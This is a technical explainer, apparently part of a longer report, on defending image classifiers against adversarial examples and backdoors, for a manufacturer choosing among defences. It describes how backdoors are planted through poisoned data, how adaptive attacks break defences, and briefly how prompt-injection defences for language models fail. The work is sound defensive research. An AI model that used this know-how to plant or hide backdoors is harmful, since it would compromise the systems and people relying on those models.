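RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and reports their robust accuracy, which is the share of test images they still classify correctly under attack. In the main tables for the CIFAR datasets, the attacks can change each pixel value by up to 8 of its 255 levels, which is about 3% of the range and hard to see. For ImageNet, they can change it by up to 4 levels.

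| Images | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Original multi-step adversarial training | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Highest-ranked model | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Highest-ranked model | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet | Average of 30 defended models | 73.1% | 46.7% |

The CIFAR figures are from April 2026. The leading CIFAR-10 model dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June. The model is a very large network trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images, and a factory could not easily do the same for its own parts. Even so, an attacker can make it misclassify images it would otherwise get right, amounting to about a fifth of the test set.

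The leaderboard understates how much accuracy defended models lose, because it compares them with an undefended model that is far from the best available. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models with undefended ones, and its most accurate undefended CIFAR-10 model reached 99.5%. On ImageNet, adversarially trained models were on average 8.5 points less accurate than undefended models with the same architecture.

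Robust accuracy also holds only for the kind of change tested. A subcontractor has no reason to keep to 3% of the brightness range, since he can put a sticker or a dab of paint on the part. A high place on the leaderboard is little evidence that a model will withstand those changes. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes in its review of defences that protection from adversarial training does not carry over from one kind of change to another.

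### Defences that failed against adaptive attackers

Many other defences looked strong until somebody designed an attack specifically for them. The same review describes tests in which such adaptive attacks defeated ten out of ten detection methods, seven of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, and all thirteen defences in a later comparison. The seven conference defences relied on obfuscated gradients, which hide the direction in which an attacker should change the image. The harmful changes still exist, and an attacker can find them with a different search.

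On RobustBench, one model that adds a filtering step to the current leader had a robust accuracy of 75.3% under the standard attacks and 73.1% under an attack that worked around the filter. Another model's robust accuracy fell from 71.3% to 64.2%. A defence published at a major conference in 2020 kept a clean accuracy of 93.8% but had a robust accuracy of 0.3%.

Randomised defences are especially hard to assess, because an attacker sees a different gradient each time. *RobustBench* (2020) excludes them from its leaderboard because they can block standard attacks without being robust. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a robust accuracy of 76.6% on CIFAR-10 for a randomised model, which is higher than the leaderboard's best. Its evaluation correctly averages over 20 random runs at each step of the attack, but the developers produced the figure themselves, so independent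 researchers should also try to break the defence.

Defences against visible patches in camera systems have the same problem. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass existing defences. One defence held up, partly because its complicated design made gradients hard to use. This is weak evidence that it is secure, because earlier defences with hidden gradients also held up until somebody tried a different attack.

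The pattern extends to language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes attacks that fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports Google's tests of eight defences against instructions hidden in the model's input. Attacks adapted to the defence did at least as well as unadapted ones in 16 of 24 cases. A low attack success rate is therefore poor evidence that a defence works unless the testers knew the defence and tried hard to defeat it.

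### Randomised smoothing

Some defences come with a proof that holds against any later attack within its assumptions. The best known is randomised smoothing, from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The smoothed model adds different random noise to many copies of a photograph and returns the class that an ordinary classifier assigns to them most often. The classifier also has to train on noisy photographs, or it will misclassify too many of the copies.

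Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the classifier gives class *A* to a noisy copy with probability *p*_A, and the runner-up's probability is *p*_B. No change to the photograph can alter the smoothed answer if its size is below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Size here means ‖δ‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If only *p*_A is known, *p*_B can be at most 1 − *p*_A, which gives *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A). The proof uses the fact that changing the photograph by δ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by ‖δ‖₂/σ standard deviations. In the worst case this lowers *p*_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), and the answer doesn't change as long as this value stays above one half.

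For example, the manufacturer could scale the pixel values to run from 0 to 1, set σ to 0.25 and classify 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph. If the model labels 950 of them "cracked", the manufacturer can be 99.9% confident that *p*_A is at least about 0.925. Since Φ⁻¹(0.925) is 1.44, the radius is 0.25 × 1.44, or 0.36.

A change of 0.36 is very small. Turning one black pixel white alters its three colour values by 1 each, a change of size √3, or about 1.73, so the guarantee doesn't cover a single white dot, let alone a sticker. Spread evenly over a colour photograph 224 pixels square, a change of 0.36 would move each value by about a quarter of one brightness level.

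Using more copies increases the radius only a little. If all 1,000 had agreed, the radius would have been 0.62, and agreement among 100,000 would raise it to 0.95. More noise gives a larger radius for the same *p*_A but makes the photographs harder to classify. The manufacturer would need 1,000 predictions per photograph, but the computer beside its line could probably not run even 50 models.

### Distilling a robust student

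If the manufacturer downloads a robust teacher, it can't count on ordinary distillation to pass the protection on to the student. Like a backdoor, the protection would have to pass through the teacher's answers to ordinary photographs, and the student can learn little from those about how steady the answers are when a pixel changes.

Robust distillation therefore puts the inner attack into the student's training:

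$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T(x_i)\,\|\,S_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\big).$$

The student learns to produce the same output for an altered photograph as the teacher produces for the original. This training needs no labels, so the manufacturer could use its unlabelled photographs. In principle the teacher need not be robust, because it processes only the original photographs.

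The manufacturer should not use the teacher's answers to the altered photographs as targets instead, because the attack might then recreate a trigger and the student might learn to respond to it, as can happen in data-free distillation.

RobustBench gives one such method, Low Temperature Distillation, a clean accuracy of 85.2% and a robust accuracy of 56.9% on CIFAR-10. Adversarial weight perturbation, a form of adversarial training without distillation, reached 85.4% and 56.2% with the same architecture and no extra data. Distillation is compatible with robustness, but in this comparison it added less than a point of robust accuracy. The leaderboard doesn't compare students with their teachers, so it can't show how much of a teacher's protection a student keeps.

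A student may lose protection simply because it is small. One group on the leaderboard trained three networks with the same method and 100 million synthetic images. The largest had a robust accuracy of 66.1%, the middle one 63.4% and the smallest 58.5%, although their clean accuracies differed by only 1.4 points. The manufacturer should therefore measure the student's robustness with an attack that uses the student's own weights.

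### Combining models against adversarial examples

Voting protects much less against adversarial examples than against backdoors. Even if the students' failures were independent, an attack that fooled each of three students 30% of the time would fool a majority 21.6% of the time. In practice, students trained on the same photographs tend to rely on the same features, so a pattern that misleads one often misleads the others. An attacker who has the students' weights, or similar models, can also treat the vote as a single larger model and search for one change that fools all three.

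Ensembles have been more useful for recovering accuracy. MixedNUTS combines an adversarially trained network with an ordinary, more accurate one. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy is 95.2% and its robust accuracy is 69.7%. A single robust network with the same architecture as its robust member scored 93.3% and 70.7%, so mixing raised clean accuracy by about two points and lowered robust accuracy by one.

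### Does adversarial training help or hinder a backdoor?

Defending a model against adversarial examples can make it more vulnerable to backdoors, as Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) found in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*. They put a small patch on 5% of the training images, choosing only images that already belonged to the class the attacker wanted the model to predict, and left the labels correct. On CIFAR-10, the resulting backdoor worked 64.1% of the time after ordinary training and 99.9% after adversarial training. Adversarial training also strengthened the backdoor on the other image datasets they tried, with smaller patches and with fewer poisoned images. A defence that gives provable guarantees had the same effect.

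Their explanation is that adversarial training teaches a model to ignore faint, fragile patterns and rely on features that survive small changes, such as a solid patch that always appears with one class.

The paper's NeurIPS (2020) meta-reviewer thought the claim of a general trade-off was too broad and preferred a narrower reading, that robust models are more likely to pick up triggers that agree with the image's true class.

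*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) supports that reading with the opposite result on handwritten digits. The attacker put an "X" on digits and labelled them 0. The backdoor worked every time after ordinary training but at most 5% of the time after adversarial training. The adversarially trained model apparently failed to learn the false labels, which contradict the digits. With 5% of the data poisoned, its error on the training images rose from 2% to 7%, about the increase one would expect if it did not predict the false labels on the poisoned images.

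According to *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), which restates this finding, a high loss on adversarially perturbed training data can indicate that much of the data contains backdoors. A team could use this as a warning sign, but it would probably miss poisoned examples with correct labels, because the model can learn them easily.

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed that the kind and size of change used in training also matter. When they trained CIFAR-10 models against changes in brightness, a backdoor attack that added a patch to correctly labelled training images succeeded more often as the allowed change grew, reaching 100% success at 12 levels. Its success rate fell close to zero at 16 levels, but clean accuracy had also fallen, to about 70%.

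Spatial adversarial training, which trains the model against small movements of the pixels, worked much better on patches, probably because moving the pixels distorts the patch. It did little against a faint picture blended over the whole image, but training against changes in brightness was effective against that. Gao and colleagues therefore combined the two kinds of training.

| Test | Trigger and labels | Type of adversarial training | Attack success, ordinary and adversarial training | Clean accuracy, ordinary and adversarial training |
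|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues, digits | Patch, correct labels | Brightness | 17.2%, 67.2% | 99.1%, 98.8% |
| Weng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Patch, correct labels | Brightness | 64.1%, 99.9% | 90.0%, 79.3% |
| Weng and colleagues, ImageNet | Patch, correct labels | Brightness | 3.9%, 65.4% | 72.4%, 55.5% |
| *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, digits | "X", false labels | Multi-step attack | 100%, 0–5% | 98–99%, 94–97% |
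| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Patch, correct labels | Spatial | 100%, 3.0% | 94.8%, 84.2% |
| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Blended picture, false labels | Brightness | 98.5%, 4.6% | 94.5%, 87.2% |
| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Average of seven backdoors | Brightness and spatial | 97.2%, 2.4% | 94.4%, 81.6% |

The combined training kept every backdoor's success rate below 6% on CIFAR-10, though one backdoor still worked 22.9% of the time on CIFAR-100. The combined training needs no trusted photographs, but a team that has some could instead use neural attention distillation, the repair that matches attention maps. In the same CIFAR-10 tests, distillation left average attack success at 7.8%, and its clean accuracy was 88.2%, almost seven points higher than that of the combined training.

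An adaptive attack designed by Gao and colleagues also failed against adversarial training, succeeding less than 3% of the time. But it succeeded at most 49% of the time on an undefended model, so a stronger attack might do more damage. Gao and colleagues tested their attack against brightness training alone, not against the combination.

Weng and colleagues also found that methods that look for poisoned images before training worked less well with adversarially trained models than with ordinary ones, while repair using triggers recovered by Neural Cleanse worked better. When the trigger was a complicated watermark on CIFAR-10 images, the attack still succeeded 39.3% of the time after repair in an ordinary model and 1.2% in an adversarially trained one. However, the poisoned images had false labels in the ordinary model's training data and correct labels in the other's, so the type of poisoning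 may account for some of the difference.

Some defences, such as I-BAU, instead use adversarial training to repair a model that already has a backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) proposes that the changes made to images in this training should match the backdoor's features while leaving the image's content recognisable. Adversarial training against faint changes in brightness may therefore fail to remove a sticker backdoor.

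### Choosing for both risks

Ordinary adversarial training protects against faint changes but makes correctly labelled poison more effective, so a team should use it only on photographs whose origin it can vouch for. If a supplier adversarially trained a downloaded teacher on pictures from the open web, an outsider's poison is more likely to have worked, and the manufacturer should raise that part of *p*.

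Gao and colleagues' combined training comes closer to serving both purposes. But to limit the loss of accuracy, it allowed brightness changes of only 2 levels, a quarter of the leaderboard's limit, and the published tests measured protection against backdoors, not robust accuracy. Weng and colleagues suggest following adversarial training with a repair based on recovered triggers. This might protect more fully against faint changes, but it requires a second procedure, and its result against adaptive attackers is uncertain.

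A proof can also cover both risks. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, extend randomised smoothing to training. Their method trains on random subsets of the data and adds noise to images, labels or both. One certificate can then cover a limited number of poisoned examples together with a limited change to the test image. Like the certificates for voting, it applies to backdoors planted through poisoned data, so it would not cover one already in a downloaded model when training starts.

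Scanning and replacing the teacher don't directly protect against adversarial examples. Controlling who can touch the parts before inspection helps with both risks, because an attacker has to get the trigger or adversarial sticker in front of the camera. Sending a random sample of accepted parts to an inspector also helps with both, because the inspector would notice an odd mark whatever its purpose. Neither measure reduces the student's accuracy.

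Adversarial training does reduce accuracy, so whether it pays depends on how common attacks are. If a share *q* of inputs are attacks and the defence lowers their success rate by Δ*s* and clean accuracy by Δ*a*, it is worth using, apart from its computing cost, roughly when

$$q\,\Delta s\,c_{\text{attack}}>\Delta a\,c_{\text{ordinary}},$$

where the two costs are those of an error caused by an attack and of an ordinary error. Suppose the defence lowers attack success by 35 points and accuracy by just one. For the website, with one attack per 1,000 uploads, an error caused by an attack would have to cost about 29 times as much as an ordinary one. That is possible if attackers concentrate on the most harmful pictures. The manufacturer expects only four attempts a year (2% of 200), and if it inspects a million parts, the ratio would have to exceed 7,000. It would do better to leave adversarial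 training out and spend the effort on controlling access to the parts.

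## What do the defences cost in accuracy and computation?

Most published figures for how much clean accuracy a defence removes come from models that researchers had deliberately backdoored. The manufacturer's teacher probably has no backdoor, since the central estimate of *p* is only 2.5% even for the riskiest of the three candidates. The manufacturer therefore mainly needs to know how much accuracy a model without a backdoor would lose, which can be much more or much less than the published figure.

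Many of the published figures come from *BackdoorBench*, a public test suite and leaderboard for image classifiers. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used it to test 16 defences against 12 attacks on four image datasets and four network designs, with five amounts of poisoned data. They concluded from 11,492 evaluations that most of the defences countered the backdoor without a large loss of clean accuracy, but they measured that loss only on backdoored models.

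### The same defence on a clean twin

Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, ran the defences on clean models as well. A tare is the weight of an empty container, which a shop subtracts to find the weight of the goods. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a backdoored model with BackdoorBench's own program.
2. Train a twin with the same settings and random seed but almost no poison. The program doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so up to ten of the twin's 50,000 training images contain the trigger. Keep the twin only if its attack success rate is below 5%.
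3. Apply the same defence, with the same settings, to both models.
4. Measure how much clean accuracy each one loses. The twin's loss is the clean-model cost.

The experiment used 11 random seeds on CIFAR-10 with the BadNets patch attack. Poisoned images made up 10% of the training set, and each defence could use a set of clean images 5% the size of the training set.

A team that doesn't know whether its model has a backdoor should expect to pay a weighted average of the two costs:

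$$\text{expected cost}=(1-p)\,c_{\text{clean}}+p\,c_{\text{backdoored}}.$$

The table gives both accuracy losses in percentage points. The last two columns apply the formula to the community fine-tune, before any scan (*p* = 0.9%) and after a scan with a 5% false-alarm rate raises an alarm (*p* = 14%). SAU (shared adversarial unlearning) searches for image changes that mislead both the suspect model and the copy being repaired, and trains the copy to resist them.

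| Defence | Clean-model cost | Cost on a backdoored model | Expected cost, *p* = 0.9% | Expected cost, *p* = 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.13 | 1.01 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Attention distillation | 0.33 | 2.10 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Fine-pruning | 1.05 | −0.22 | 1.04 | 0.87 |
| Neuron pruning | 2.49 | 6.50 | 2.53 | 3.05 |
| SAU | 2.70 | 1.39 | 2.69 | 2.52 |
| I-BAU | 5.70 | 3.85 | 5.68 | 5.44 |

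At *p* = 0.9%, the expected accuracy loss from fine-tuning is 0.991 × 0.13 + 0.009 × 1.01, or about 0.14 points. For I-BAU, the loss is 0.991 × 5.70 + 0.009 × 3.85, or about 5.68 points. If these figures applied to the factory, fine-tuning would cause about 1,400 extra mistakes in a million parts and I-BAU about 57,000. A manufacturer that relied on the figures for backdoored models would overestimate the loss from fine-tuning about sevenfold and underestimate the loss from I-BAU by about a third.

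I-BAU reduces the accuracy of clean models more than that of backdoored ones because clean models start out more accurate. The clean twins averaged 93.7% and the backdoored models 91.6% before the defence, and both averaged about 88% after it. Such differences in starting accuracy make it hard to tell how much of any loss comes from removing the backdoor itself, and Xu and colleagues do not try to isolate that part.

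The defence with the lowest expected cost can also depend on *p*. Fine-pruning looks better than fine-tuning on a backdoored model, but with these averages its expected cost is lower only if *p* exceeds about 43%. Xu and colleagues found four reversals of this kind with BadNets. None of them recurred with two other attacks, so the manufacturer shouldn't rely on the exact threshold.

The 2.49-point loss for neuron pruning is optimistic, because BackdoorBench sets the amount of pruning by measuring attack success on test images, which requires the trigger. With a rule that a real user could apply, the accuracy loss on clean models rose to 6.44 points. Even under the original rule, the 95% interval ran from 0.4 to 4.6 points. *TARE* is also a recent preprint, and its main experiments use only the two CIFAR datasets. Xu and colleagues tried the method on language models too but base no claims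 on the results. The manufacturer can use the table to see how widely the losses vary, but it needs its own measurements to estimate the loss from a particular defence.

### When a repair seems to improve accuracy

Some papers report that their defence made the model more accurate. Xu and colleagues traced several of these gains to BackdoorBench's learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training so that the weights can settle.

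BackdoorBench lowers the learning rate gradually over 100 passes through the data for most attacks. For three of them (WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware), its settings file schedules the first reduction at pass 100, when training is already over. The original versions of these attacks trained for 600 to 1,000 passes, and BackdoorBench shortened the training without moving the reductions. The resulting models are undertrained, so their accuracy rises when fine-tuning trains them further with a schedule that works.

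Xu and colleagues checked this explanation by swapping only the learning-rate schedules of WaNet and BadNets. The table shows the average accuracy clean models lose from fine-tuning, fine-pruning and attention distillation, with negative values indicating gains.

| Twin's training settings | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy before repair | Average cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, as supplied | Never lowered | 91.50% | −1.84 |
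| WaNet, swapped | Lowered | 94.18% | 0.78 |
| BadNets, as supplied | Lowered | 93.71% | 0.50 |
| BadNets, swapped | Never lowered | 91.09% | −2.08 |

The gain followed the schedule and not the attack, and it appeared in models that had no backdoor to remove.

BackdoorBench's overall score makes such gains hard to notice. The score, called the defence effectiveness rating, is

$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{acc}})+1}{2},$$

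where Δ_ASR is the fall in attack success and Δ_acc the fall in clean accuracy. If attack success falls by 90 points, the rating is 0.95 whether accuracy stays the same or rises by two points, because the formula counts every gain as zero.

Xu and colleagues read 48 papers proposing defences and found two whose claims of no accuracy loss depended on undertrained models. One of them, CGD, reported a 3.4% accuracy gain over no defence for WaNet. When Xu and colleagues ran CGD's code on a clean twin, accuracy rose by 2.43 points with the original schedule but fell by 0.41 points with the corrected one. Only one person classified the papers, so the count of two is less certain than the experimental result.

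A downloaded teacher may also be undertrained. If fine-tuning raises its accuracy, the manufacturer benefits, but the gain doesn't show whether the teacher had a backdoor or whether the repair removed it.

### Cheap repairs often leave the backdoor in place

Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and attention distillation have the three smallest accuracy losses in the clean-model column. Against BadNets, each cut attack success to 5% or less in all 11 seeds. Xu and colleagues also tried them on four other attacks, which blend a faint picture into the image, add a smooth low-frequency pattern, alter the image's frequencies or imitate a reflection. The clean-model accuracy loss was still about a point or less, but the three defences removed the backdoor in only 1 of 69 cases in total.

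Neuron pruning worked in at least half of the cases for each of the four attacks. It lowered the accuracy of clean models by 1.4 to 4.7 points, again with the amount of pruning chosen based on attack success.

A repair that changes a model very little can preserve its accuracy but also leave the backdoor in place. Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning often left more of a backdoor behind when 5% of the training images were poisoned than when 10% were. Before fine-tuning, the backdoored model classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly at 5% poisoning, compared with 92% at 10%. Fine-tuning therefore had little to correct at 5% and changed the network's activations much less.

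Stronger fine-tuning reduces accuracy more. In a second set of CIFAR-10 experiments, Xu and colleagues trained the backdoored models with a different recipe. Fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01 then cleared the backdoor from none of the 14 BadNets models. A rate of 0.05 cleared it from all 14, but lowered the accuracy of their clean counterparts by 4.36 points, compared with 0.13 in the first table. The loss also depends on how much trusted data the defender has. Fine-pruning lowered a clean model's accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the training data and by 0.28 points when the defender had all of it.

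Good accuracy after a repair therefore does not show that the backdoor is gone. *BadTime* (2025) reports the same problem for models that forecast time series. A considerable part of the backdoor survived three repairs when the defender had 5% or 10% of the training data, and the repairs removed it almost entirely only when the defender had 50%. Accuracy on clean data stayed close to that of a clean model throughout.

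A defence can also score well on attack success by ruining the model, since a network that only guesses may rarely give the attacker's answer. Anti-backdoor learning, which sets aside the easiest training images and then unlearns them, lowered the BadNets twins' accuracy by 33 points on average and ruined 41 of 50 twins across several attacks. Their training data held hardly any poison, so the method had set aside ordinary images. This can also happen with more poison. When Wu and colleagues tested the method on an attack that keeps the labels correct, all 500 images it set aside were clean at 5% poison, while all 500 were poisoned at 10%.

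### What happens on harder images

Published papers give buyers little information about how defences affect accuracy and computation. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers and found that only about 5% report running time. About 48% of those from AI conferences and 39% of those from security conferences report clean accuracy after the defence, and most papers don't discuss what the defence does to a clean model. By the reviewers' count, 73% tested their defence only on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 58% considered an adaptive attacker.

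Abad and colleagues tested 15 defences against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They used four network designs and ran more than 3,000 experiments, some without an attack. The table gives average accuracy in the runs without an attack. The first row is the average of the four designs without a defence.

| Defence | When it acts | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
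|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.9% | 69.4% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | During training | 79.9% | 69.7% |
| PDB | During training | 71.6% | Failed |
| Spectral Signatures | During training | 69.1% | 0.1% |
| Attention distillation | After training | 68.3% | 0.1% |
| I-BAU | After training | 39.6% | 1.2% |
| BadExpert | After training | 82.4% | 78.7% |
| Meta-Sift | Before training | 12.6% | 70.9% |

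Attention distillation and Spectral Signatures reduced the ImageNet models to about the accuracy of guessing, which is 0.1% with 1,000 classes. The averages leave out failed runs, which probably explains why BadExpert scores higher than no defence. Small differences in the table therefore mean little.

BadExpert preserved accuracy, but attacks still succeeded 57% to 69% of the time on ImageNet. Anti-backdoor learning did not reduce the accuracy of clean ImageNet models, but accuracy fell to 0.2% or less once 0.5% of the images were poisoned. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Xu and colleagues, it ruined the accuracy of clean models, so its effect in one setting is a poor guide to its effect in another.

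Meta-Sift, which selects a clean subset of the training images before training starts, was the only defence that worked on ImageNet with all four designs. Attack success was at most about 1%, and accuracy stayed between roughly 66% and 80%, depending on the design. But on CIFAR-100, accuracy was below 13%, and 47.5% of attacks still succeeded with 5% poison. This may be because CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so a subset leaves too few to learn from. The manufacturer doesn't have the supplier's training data, so it could not use Meta-Sift on a downloaded teacher.

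These collapses probably overstate what a careful team would lose. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings, which they acknowledge may have underestimated several of them. A manufacturer whose classifier's accuracy fell to chance would notice and try gentler settings. But it could not tell how much of the backdoor those settings left in place, so the default results still show that settings chosen on small images may not work on larger ones.

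They also tested three detectors on ten backdoored models. Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN found successful BadNets backdoors across the network designs but missed successful Narcissus backdoors, which keep the labels correct. The test did not measure false alarms because every model was backdoored, but the twins trained by Xu and colleagues give some idea of them. Neural Cleanse falsely flagged 5 of the 11 twins in the BadNets test, and the repair that followed lowered their accuracy by an average of 2.71 points, or about 1.2 points averaged over all 11. Repairing a model after every alarm therefore reduces accuracy when the alarms are false, which is another reason to test a recovered trigger before acting on it.

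### Running time

Three of the defences that Abad and colleagues tested (PDB, AIBD and one based on clustering) did not finish some runs within ten hours. Several ImageNet runs exceeded a 24-hour limit, and some failed after using more than 300 GB of memory. Some defences took longer on clean models than on backdoored ones, so a time measured on a backdoored model can underestimate the time needed for a clean one. The successful runs took more than 170 days of computation in total, not counting two of the detectors.

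Most of the other evidence comes from people timing their own methods. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) compares several repairs of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters that answers questions about pictures. The paper's own method, OrthoPurify, briefly fine-tunes the model on 64 clean examples and then removes certain directions from the weights.

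| Repair of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Time | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 25 minutes | 98.4% |
| Fine-pruning | 29 minutes | 0.6% |
| Neuron pruning | 2.6 hours | 74.2% |
| OrthoPurify | 46 seconds | 0% |

The slowest repair performed much worse than the best one. OrthoPurify ran on one graphics card, while the others ran on two. All four results are for a single attack, and fine-pruning's success did not extend to other attacks and models.

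A fast defence is also not necessarily an effective one. CLP, a pruning method that needs no data, takes about two seconds in the tests reported in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. On LLaVA it left attack success at 59.8%. The slowest methods in those tests were those that reconstruct a trigger. Their running time grows with the number of classes because they run a separate search for each class, so a teacher with three classes needs three searches and an ImageNet classifier needs 1,000. *BAN*, a presentation by the developers of the rival detector, notes this growth for Neural Cleanse and Unicorn.

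Repairing a language model can be fairly quick. The dummy backdoor method took Iwahana and colleagues less than nine minutes per model on one graphics card. *Patronus* (2025) reports about five and a half minutes per pass for a repair that needs three passes. In *Lethe*, which dilutes a backdoor by merging models, the repair took 20 to 35 minutes, while fine-tuning and attention distillation took more than 150. The hardware and models differ, so these times don't show which method is fastest.

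Even the 2.6-hour repair would cost less than $20 on two data-centre GPUs, at the $3 an hour assumed earlier for each. If the manufacturer tested the repairs by planting backdoors in 29 copies of a model that size and repairing each one, neuron pruning would take about 75 hours in total and fine-pruning about 14.

### Measuring the cost on one's own model

Without the supplier's data, the manufacturer can't train an exact twin of a downloaded teacher. Xu and colleagues tested a substitute, a separate clean model with the same design and training recipe. For fine-tuning, fine-pruning, attention distillation and SAU, its results differed from the twin's by an average of 0.12 to 0.68 points. For neuron pruning, I-BAU, Neural Cleanse and anti-backdoor learning, the difference was 1.6 to 6.8 points, so a team would have to average over several models. A substitute with a different design is useful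 only for ranking defences.

It is easier to find a substitute for the student, because the manufacturer chooses its design and trains it:

1. Train at least three clean reference models with the student's design and different random seeds, using trusted photographs. Continue ordinary training briefly to check that their accuracy has stopped rising.
2. Fix the defence's settings and the number of trusted photographs it may use, without looking at attack success.
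3. Apply the defence to each reference model, and to copies in which the manufacturer has planted known backdoors.
4. Compare each model's answers before and after on photographs that neither the training nor the defence used. Count missed faults and wrongly rejected sound parts separately, because they cost different amounts.
5. Record the running time, the peak memory and any run that fails.
6. Average the results and put them into the expected-cost formula, using the value of *p* after any scan.

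A small trusted dataset limits the precision of the fourth step. Let *d* be the share of photographs on which exactly one of the two versions is right, and Δ the change in accuracy. With *n* photographs, the standard error of Δ is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}}.$$

If *d* is 2% and the manufacturer has 1,000 labelled photographs, the standard error is about 0.45 points and the 95% margin of error is about 0.9 points. The manufacturer could then detect a loss as large as I-BAU's, but not one of 0.13 points. Reducing the margin to 0.13 points would take about 45,000 photographs.

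The manufacturer needs to label only the photographs on which the two versions disagree, because the others can't affect the difference in accuracy. It can run both versions on 45,000 unlabelled photographs from the line and ask inspectors to label the disagreements. If the versions disagree on 2% of the photographs, the inspectors have 900 to label. Even before they start, the manufacturer knows that the defence lowered accuracy on that sample by at most 2 percentage points.

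## How do the estimates combine into a choice?

The manufacturer can now estimate *p*, *t* and how much each defence would reduce accuracy. It should first drop the options it cannot use. It can then compare the rest directly by converting these estimates into money.

### Options to rule out first

Limited access and a limited budget each rule out some defences. For example, a team that can use its teacher model only through an interface cannot repair it, and the manufacturer probably cannot run a vote among 50 classifiers.

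The law may also rule out doing nothing. The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Article 15(5) requires such systems to withstand attacks by outsiders who exploit their weaknesses. The text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, lists poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and adversarial examples. Providers must take measures suited to the circumstances and risks, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks.

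These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*). The regulation also amends the EU's rules on machinery, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so a factory should check both laws.

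A camera that sorts parts might be high-risk if it serves as a safety component of a machine or product, but using AI does not by itself make it high-risk. The manufacturer needs legal advice on that point. If the system is high-risk, the manufacturer would struggle to justify accepting a known danger without taking any measures. A calculation like the one below could help the manufacturer explain why it chose particular measures, though Article 15(5) does not say that such a calculation is enough.

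Technical guidance doesn't settle the choice either. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy cited earlier, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) deliberately leave aside how organisations should decide, and they don't recommend how much risk to tolerate. They describe protection against poisoned models in the supply chain as a critical open problem. They note that most backdoor defences were designed for image classifiers and fixed triggers, and that many defences come without any proof. They still consider testing useful because it can make an attack take more effort than some attackers will put in.

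The manufacturer can compare defences on several measures at once. If one option costs less, gives higher accuracy and leaves less risk than another, the manufacturer can drop the worse one without exact estimates for either.

### The expected-cost formula

For each remaining option, the expected cost is

$$C = M + vA + p\,t\,u\,L.$$

*M* is the money the manufacturer spends on the option, *A* is the accuracy lost in percentage points, and *v* is the value of one point. The last term, the expected loss from a backdoor, is the product of the prior probability *p* that the model has a backdoor, the probability *t* that the backdoor survives, the chance *u* that somebody uses a surviving backdoor, and the money *L* lost if they do. *A* is an average over clean and backdoored models, weighted by *p*.

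All the amounts must cover the same period. In this example they cover one year, after which the manufacturer expects to review the model. Apart from the accuracy figures for fine-tuning, every input is an assumption:

- One point of accuracy is worth $20,000 a year. On a line that inspects a million parts, a point is 10,000 mistakes, so each mistake costs $2.
- Somebody uses a surviving backdoor with a probability of 20%, and the loss is then $5 million.
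- Without treatment, *t* is 0.5. Fine-tuning costs $1,000 and lowers it to 0.15.
- Fine-tuning costs 0.13 points of accuracy on a clean model and 1.01 on a backdoored one, as Xu and colleagues measured with small photographs.
- Replacing the teacher costs $40,000. The new teacher has a *p* of 0.1% and a *t* of 0.5, and the student loses no accuracy.

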